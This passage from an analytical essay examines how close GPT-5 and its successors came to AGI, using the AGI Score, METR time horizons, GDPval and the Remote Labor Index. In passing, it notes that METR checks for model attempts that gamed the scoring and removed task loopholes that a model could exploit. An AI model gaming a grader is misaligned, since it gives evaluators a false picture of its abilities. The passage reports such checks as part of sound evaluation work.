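Here *s1* to *s10* are the ten domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Lower values of *p* penalize weaknesses more, so the harmonic mean of 90% and 10% is only 18%. As *p* falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's score is the average of *M(p)* over values of *p* from −1 to 1.

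Fourati used the first version of GPT-5's scores, which totaled 58%. He got 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and nearly 0% at *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1. GPT-5's average over the whole range was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. With the revised total of 57%, GPT-5's average is about 23%.

Fourati also uses a floor of 0.000001 to stop the zero from breaking the formula. He writes the formula for scores from 0 to 100, but it gives his geometric mean of 16% only if the scores run from 0 to 1. With scores from 0 to 100, the same floor would give about 10%. The final score depends less on the floor. It is about 22% with a floor close to zero, 23% with Fourati's floor and 28% with a floor of 0.001. The floor is arbitrary, but it isn't the main reason the result is so low.

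The range of *p* matters much more. If one domain score is zero, *M(p)* is close to zero for most of the negative half of the range, so including that half roughly halves the final score. If Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 45%. He chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range that penalizes imbalance without reducing every uneven profile's score to zero, but other ranges could also count as moderate.

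A recalculation from the revised scores shows how much the results depend on memory storage. The middle column of results leaves that domain out. The last column shows the results if GPT-5 had passed one storage test worth one point, such as remembering a user's preferences for a week.

| Rule | All ten domains | Without memory storage | With one storage test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 63% | 58% |
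| Geometric mean | 0% | 58% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% | 37% |
| Fourati's measure, with his floor | 23% | 58% | 48% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% | 10% |

GPT-5's 24% on Fourati's measure is mostly a consequence of its zero for memory storage. Remembering one user preference, such as a liking for the Oxford comma, would have doubled the score. Without memory storage, the measure gives almost the same result as the ordinary average, because GPT-5's other weaknesses, including its 30% for speed, barely lower it.

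Fourati would probably consider this a strength. He modelled an imaginary successor with a storage score of 30% and concluded that small improvements in the weakest ability should bring disproportionate gains. That is plausible for the first useful amount of memory, but a jump from 23% to 48% for one preference test is hard to defend. The case of Henry Molaison is also evidence against such a large penalty. After an operation in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories, but he still got normal scores on IQ tests. His amnesia was a severe disability that left him needing care for the rest of his life, but few people would say it had removed most of his intelligence.

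The method also gives lower scores the more finely the domains are divided. When Fourati applied an unweighted geometric mean to the tests within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that domain fell from 70% to 5%, mainly because it had failed the card-sorting test, worth one point in ten. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. By the same rule, a tone-deaf person with otherwise perfect hearing would score about 6% for hearing.

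Fourati offers GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as outside support, because he regards them as close to his 24%. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of the puzzles and GPT-5 at high effort about 10%. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and the ARC-AGI-2 figure depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored 65.7%, which is much closer to the ordinary average of 57%. The puzzles also don't require a model to remember anything from one day to the next. A model with no memory storage but full marks in the other nine domains might solve all of them, yet Fourati's measure would give it only about 38%.

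His criticism of the average is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with it. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which supports a stricter rule than averaging. They warn that a model could have an AGI Score of 90% with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a form of "amnesia". They therefore publish the whole profile beside the total. This is better than any single formula, because readers can see the zero and decide how much it matters for their purpose.

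GPT-5 was not AGI by the paper's definition under any rule in the table, because every rule gives 100% only if all ten domains are at 100%, and GPT-5 reached that in two. The choice of rule affects only how far below 100% it scored.

### Objections to the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, while dropping vision, hearing and speed altogether would raise it to 63%. Even these large changes to the weights would move the total far less than replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric one.

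Images and sound also count for more than the equal weighting of the domains suggests, because a model that handles them badly loses points in several domains. Eight of the ten points for working memory involve images, video or sound, as do the twenty points for vision and hearing. GPT-5 lost 16 of these 28 points, more than a third of the 43 it was missing overall. A critic could fairly object that the AGI Score gives the senses too much weight for a system that people mostly use through text. But the definition compares AI with a well-educated adult, who can usually follow a film and read a clock.

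### Giving human tests to a machine

The domains and many of the tests come from research on people, and a test that measures an ability in people may not measure it in a machine. A person who does well on a reasoning puzzle has probably reasoned, but a model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports a related warning from Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, who compares the flaws of AGI tests with those of human IQ tests such as Raven's matrices.

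Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They define each ability by a task rather than by one set of questions, so testers can write new questions or reword old ones to catch a model that has memorised the answers. For induction, they used two private sets of Raven's matrices. They treat the result only as a measure of abstract reasoning, although in a person it would also be a sign of overall intelligence.

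The scoring method deals with memorised answers better than it deals with the meaning of the total. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a combined score can be used to estimate abilities that nobody tested. GPT-5's scores were much less even, with full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage. We therefore can't safely infer its untested abilities from the total, and 57% is better read as a count of the tests it passed than as a kind of IQ.

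A LessWrong post from 30 October 2025, *a bad definition of agi*, objects to the assumption that a mind is a single self-contained unit. It cites the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which each member of an alien species is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five thinks as one person. An AI's parts might likewise be intelligent only in combination, so testing it with some of them switched off would be like testing one member of the pack.

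This matters most for the zero in memory storage. Software around a chatbot can save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which might be enough to pass several of the storage tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Their main examples are using very long inputs in place of long-term memory, and web search in place of accurate recall. They argue that very long inputs are inefficient and expensive, and that they fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

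The LessWrong post suggests that a chain of thought is a contortion too, since it uses the model's skill at writing to make up for weak reasoning. GPT-5 presumably used one for some of its answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it credit for them. They are also inconsistent about web search, which their rules allow for questions about current affairs but forbid in the hallucination test.

A model needs outside software to use a search engine, but not to produce a chain of thought. That could justify treating the two differently, but only for someone who wants to measure the model alone. A company that wants to use GPT-5 would care whether the complete system remembers its instructions next week, and would have no reason to switch the notes off. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that software that preserves a model's earlier reasoning can make a large difference.

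If GPT-5 had earned every storage point by using saved notes, its AGI Score would have been 67%, and Fourati's measure would have risen to about 61%. It would be useful to publish results both with and without such tools. But full marks would not have resolved Altman's worry about continual learning. Most of the storage tests measure whether a model retains information after a delay, which it can do with saved notes. They don't measure the ability Dwarkesh Patel found missing, which is getting better at a job with practice.

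The LessWrong post also points out that the definition could mean either that some AGIs would score 100% or that all of them would. If only the first is true, a lower score can't prove that a system isn't AGI. An AI that ran a laboratory well but couldn't judge a musical rhythm would score below 100%, and many people would still call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they are defining human-level breadth, and that a system with different strengths needs a different name. They list separate terms for other kinds of AI, such as "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

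### Forecasts and newer models

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the 57% to mean that AI was already about halfway to AGI, and they expected ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the remaining distance. In a later note on the piece, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50% chance of an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

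The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A simple projection from that pace gives a similar date for reaching 95%, around September 2028. But GPT-5 made all its gains in seven of the ten domains. It did no better than GPT-4 in the other three, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which accounted for 23 of the 43 points it still lacked. A score of 95% also requires at least half the available points for memory storage, where both models scored zero.

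The essay *Continual Learning* goes further and argues that this gap makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict. Two zeros in a row give no trend to extend, but they don't show that the problem is hard, since mathematics went from 4 points to 10 and reasoning from 0 to 7 between the same two models. Khoja's forecast is a reasonable guess, but it depends on a solution to the memory problem, and GPT-5's score provides no evidence about that.

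The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is for a model from August 2025, and newer models would probably do better. For example, scores rose steeply during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which the researchers relate to their adaptation test. But they have not published a newer total that would show how much of the gap has closed.

The score played little part in the renewed argument about AGI in September 2026. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped write a definition with a scoring system, but according to Forrester he turned instead to ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence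 than for AGI.

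## How long a task o1, o3 and GPT-5 could complete

The AGI Score measures abilities separately, so it doesn't show whether a model can combine them to complete a task. METR's 50% time horizon is a better guide to this because METR gives models whole tasks. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

GPT-5's time horizon measures how hard a task it could manage, expressed as the time a person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

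### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between a minute and about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the test-taker works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it.
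- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

METR then estimates a model's horizon in four steps.

1. It times people. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the models, and paid bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates one.
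2. It runs the model about eight times on each task. Software around the model, called a scaffold, lets it run commands and see what happens.
3. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff also look for attempts in which the model gamed the scoring.
4. It fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

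```
Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *b* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found that this held well on average, with the logarithm of human time explaining about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty.

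The 50% standard is less lenient than it sounds, because the professionals often failed too. METR used only 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, discarding the failures and some attempts that broke the rules, for example by using banned AI tools. A task's length is therefore based only on the people who completed it. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

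### The estimates for the three models

o1's horizon was about 40 minutes, according to the chart that Lee read in April 2026. METR has published two sets of figures for o3 and GPT-5. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |

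The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 are wide and overlap a great deal, but much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model in a similar way. If the collection happens to contain unusually easy two-hour tasks, METR will overestimate both models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend across models more than any single model's figure. Despite the overlap, we can be fairly confident that GPT-5 was ahead of o3 at these tasks, but much less confident that its horizon was over two hours.

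o1 had particular trouble working as an agent. METR had to give it a slightly different scaffold because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to their results. Kwa and colleagues also examined 32 of its failed attempts. In 16, o1 gave up partway, either submitting a nonsensical answer or not checking its solution. In only two did it keep repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 12 of 31 failures for a version of GPT-4. o1 was therefore much better than GPT-4 at changing course after a mistake, although the comparison isn't exact because o1 was failing at harder tasks. This fits Altman's description of o1 as a step towards agents, OpenAI's third level, but it also shows how much was missing.

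### Why the estimates changed

METR raised its estimate of o3's time horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55% after revising its tests, though neither model had changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

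METR tested the effects of the new software and the new tasks on o3's estimate separately. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software, Vivaria, and 78 minutes with the new software, Inspect, so the new software appeared to make o3 perform slightly worse. On the new tasks, the two programs gave 116 and 119 minutes. The new tasks must therefore have caused the rise in o3's estimate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so estimates from the old and new tasks don't measure exactly the same thing.

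In March 2026, METR found a statistical mistake in how it fitted its curves. The procedure penalized steep curves, a form of regularization that can stop a curve from following random noise too closely. The penalty had made every model's curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, which exaggerates its horizon. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the chart, fell from about 14½ hours to 12.

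The corrected chart that Lee read in April gives about three hours for GPT-5, between METR's two earlier figures. For o3, the January figure of about two hours is probably still close, because the mistake affected models in the middle of the range less. All the estimates for GPT-5 are well inside the confidence interval METR gave in August 2025. Quoting its horizon as "2 hours and 17 minutes" makes the measurement seem far more precise than it was.

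On that chart, the horizon went from 40 minutes for o1 to about three hours for GPT-5, a little over two doublings in eight months. This was faster than the trend Kwa and colleagues had found, of one doubling about every seven months since 2019. On LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. That is evidence against Cowen's view that o3 crossed a line that earlier models had not, at least for the kind of work METR tests.

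### How the required success rate changes the result

METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which are much shorter. On LessWrong, *tdko's shortform* gives METR's figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, and a reply in the thread gives the confidence interval as 8 to 65 minutes. The same evidence therefore puts GPT-5's time horizon at two hours by one standard and only 25 minutes by the other.

These two figures are enough to work out the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task on which a model succeeds with probability *p*:

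```
p-horizon = h × (1/p - 1)^(1/b)
```

For *p* = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Since *h* is 137 minutes and the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, *b* is ln 4 ÷ ln(137/25), or about 0.8. We can use this value to calculate horizons that METR did not publish.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
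| 90% | about 9 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | under 4 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | Extrapolation |

The same curve, again extrapolated, predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on about 26% of eight-hour tasks, so its abilities didn't stop abruptly at two hours.

The extrapolated figures are very uncertain. If we keep the 50% horizon at 137 minutes and move the 80% horizon from the bottom of its confidence interval to the top, the 90% horizon rises from under 2 minutes to about 42, and predicted success on an eight-hour task falls from 35% to 9%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

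Time horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model that can do 2-minute tasks reliably should therefore need only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks as reliably. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small improvement in ability could have raised it a lot. The 50% horizons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 are all above 30 minutes, where a difference in horizon is a better guide to a difference in ability.

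The appropriate success rate depends on how people use the model. If a programmer gives each task to GPT-5 first and does it by hand when GPT-5 fails, a 50% success rate saves time as long as writing the request and checking the result takes less than half as long as the task itself. If nobody checks the work, 50% is useless for most purposes. Assuming failures are independent, a project that needs ten such tasks to all succeed would work about 0.1% of the time at 50% success per task, and about 35% of the time at 90%.

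Requiring greater reliability can cancel out a lot of progress. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour. At 80% reliability, it was therefore limited to shorter tasks than GPT-5 could complete at 50% reliability.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not GPT-5's chance on each one. On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on only one task in 256.

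More attempts would therefore have helped less than the 50% figure suggests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But five attempts would do little for the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, so even with a perfect way to pick out the right answer, it would have solved only about two-thirds of the tasks. A user also can't tell from the horizon which tasks GPT-5 can do, which is the practical difficulty behind Mollick's phrase "Jagged AGI".

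### Why a time horizon does not give a level of AGI

No particular horizon counts as AGI. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the chart often imply that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart is better evidence of how fast models are improving at a particular kind of task than of how close they are to AGI.

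Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its results don't transfer directly to other work. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a follow-up study of other fields. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their absolute lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If GPT-5's horizon in some other kind of work were a hundred times shorter than in software, it would be about 80 seconds. A definition of AGI that covers most jobs, like the one in OpenAI's charter, would have to take into account the fields where models are weak.

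The tasks are also much tidier than most work, because a program must be able to mark them. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of a given length, each additional point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about 8%. But models improved at similar rates on tidier and messier tasks, so the tidiness of the tasks casts more doubt on the length of GPT-5's horizon than on the trend.

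Passing a test is also easier than doing work that someone would accept. In other follow-up research, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used an automatic test.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. METR's professionals were skilled but had never seen the projects, so they were more like new contractors than established employees. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to GPT-5, a problem that took a contractor 137 minutes would take a maintainer between 8 and 27 minutes, so GPT-5 would impress the maintainer much less than it would impress someone who had just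 hired a contractor.

These gaps may explain why people who work with the models every day often find the horizons hard to believe. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons for late-2026 models with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capability. If OpenAI and Google based their figures on how long their own engineers would take, the engineers' familiarity with the code could also explain much of the gap. But even if the ratios were half as large, a horizon would be a poor guide to the length of job a company can hand over.

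Finally, a horizon twice as long does not mean a model is twice as capable. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. METR's scale improves on a plain percentage because minutes of human work mean something outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian's flat region shows that equal steps on the scale aren't always equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

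METR's estimates are therefore compatible with most of the other verdicts on these models. Marcus could cite the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, and Cowen could cite the ones it always solved. A more direct test of economic value would give models work that clients pay for, as some researchers have done with freelance projects.

### Longer horizons in late 2026

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models newer than GPT-5, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The length of the tasks frontier models can complete is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about 13 times as long as GPT-5 could. At that pace, the increase would take a little over 13 months, which is about the time between the two models' releases.

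The increase surprised even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

But METR can't measure such long horizons as well as it measured GPT-5's. Its 228-task collection has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. Its estimates are usually within a factor of four of the true length, but the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. METR calculates that allowing for this could reduce Claude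 Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25% to 40%, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. It found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, including o1, o3 and GPT-5.

A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems, and METR thinks the model's high scores on them were legitimate. Cotra gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

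In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which METR (2026) reported were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on a single machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on "verifiable tasks", whose results can be checked.

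METR could solve this by writing longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Getting three successful times for each of 30 forty-hour tasks would require 3,600 hours of paid work, even if nobody failed, compared with 2,529 hours for all the timings in the original study. By the time the results were ready, the new tasks might also be too easy for the models.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they would take people, and found that the exponential trend had continued. It also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who did not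 consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

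## GPT-5 compared with people doing paid work

METR needed tasks that a program could mark, which ruled out much paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", so a more direct test is to give a model jobs that people do for money and have people judge the results. Two such tests in autumn 2025 left opposite impressions of GPT-5. In OpenAI's test, it matched or beat an experienced professional 39% of the time. In a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, it completed 1.7% of freelance projects acceptably.

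### GDPval

OpenAI named its test GDPval, after gross domestic product. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, they picked up to five occupations with the highest total wages, considering only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

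People from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each writer supplied a request, any files needed, and a finished piece of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a typical task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quotation for a client as a spreadsheet, using a price list and World Health Organization standards that the manager must look up.

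OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks and published results for 220 of them, five per occupation. The task writers estimated that the tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

OpenAI then hired other professionals from the same occupations as graders. Each grader saw the request and its files, then ranked several pieces of work without being told which person or model had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. GPT-5 attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because the models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

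| Model | As good as the professional's work, or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% |
| o3 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |

The 39.0% almost certainly includes ties. The paper's appendix labels the figures for OpenAI's models "win rates", which would normally exclude ties, but CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports that GPT-5 "won or drew" 38.8% of the time. Either way, 39.0% is well below the "roughly half" that OpenAI had claimed at GPT-5's launch seven weeks earlier, based on an internal test that also covered more than 40 occupations.

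A loss did not usually mean that GPT-5's work was useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the losing pieces. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and just under half were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the experts judged GPT-5's version to be better after all. If these proportions hold for all its losses, experts would have considered about 82% of GPT-5's work usable. About 2% would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or advising someone to commit fraud.

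Many of the losses came from poor presentation. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to turn its documents into images and inspect them removed the squares, and this instruction combined with other layout advice raised its score by five points. Patwardhan and colleagues report in a revised version of the paper that higher reasoning effort also helped, adding up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3.

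### The Remote Labor Index

Dan Hendrycks had deliberately left economic value out of the AGI Score. In the same month, he and a largely different team published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measured only economic value. The team bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and kept 240 after checking them, including a few dozen from other sources.

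Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work that the freelancer produced. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

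Three evaluators compared the model's work with the freelancer's from the point of view of a "reasonable client". The model passed if most of them thought its work met the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that the client would accept it.

GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the projects, or about four of the 240. The freelancers' prices for those projects add up to $1,180, out of $143,991 for all 240. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5%, only about two more projects. Mazeika and colleagues did not test o3.

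Most of the failures across the six systems tested were clear-cut. Evaluators judged 46% of the work poor quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some pieces had several faults. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

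### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Did graders know which work was the model's? | Not officially | Yes |
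| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The length of the freelance projects might explain GPT-5's low score on them. On average, a project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project were like four GDPval tasks in a row, and GPT-5 had to match the professional on all of them, it would succeed 0.39^4, or 2.3%, of the time, which is close to its actual score.

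But length is probably not the main cause. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. On GDPval, by contrast, scores are highest for tasks of under two hours and fall steadily after that. The Remote Labor Index result is also a problem for applying METR's time horizons to this kind of work.

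A whole project is also harder than a single document because its parts have to agree. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader who saw only the picture might have accepted the work.

The instructions probably explain some of the gap too. GDPval's requests typically specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. A client's brief can leave more to the freelancer's judgment. However, Mazeika and colleagues checked that their briefs and files contained enough information to complete each project, so GPT-5 was not simply guessing what the client wanted.

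The difference in standards can't explain the gap between 39% and 1.7%. OpenAI's standard was the stricter one, since work can be good enough for a client and still be worse than a professional's. If OpenAI had asked its graders only whether GPT-5's work was usable, the score would have been about 82%, and the gap would have been wider. The evaluators of the freelance projects knew which work came from a model, which may have made them harsher, but no client would accept an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one.

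The type of work is probably the biggest cause. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web-based viewer, such as back-end programming. As Brand and Burnham point out, this tilted the collection towards multimedia, where GPT-5 was weak. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it four points out of ten for vision, and it could not open audio files directly. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game they had just built.

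GPT-5 did less well on some kinds of office work, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) reports that its win rate was only 22% on GDPval tasks with plain-text answers. Those tasks come from different occupations than the spreadsheet and slide tasks, so the format may not be the cause of the low rate.

### Objections to the two tests

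Brand and Burnham's main complaint about the Remote Labor Index is that the first round of tests gave the models a poor chance of succeeding. An agent had one hour for work that took people 29 hours on average, and its computer had little of the relevant software. One of the two set-ups used Linux, which doesn't run popular programs such as Photoshop, so agents there had to use weaker substitutes. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that each project also had a budget of $30.

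The researchers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and allowed much more time. Even then, Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than GPT-5, scored only about 4%. A better set-up might have doubled GPT-5's score, but would hardly have brought it near 39%.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that their evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the work was bad, and two people who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about 94% of the time. The obvious faults in the work are a better reason to trust the result.

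The usual objection to GDPval is that its tasks are too tidy. Brand and Burnham note that it doesn't require a model to find the right files among hundreds of irrelevant ones, keep company policy in mind, or ask the boss what the request means, as a real employee has to. OpenAI's best reply is that its graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. That is a fair defence of the individual requests, but it doesn't cover the conversations and drafts that normally come before and after them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left these out, along with proprietary software and work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

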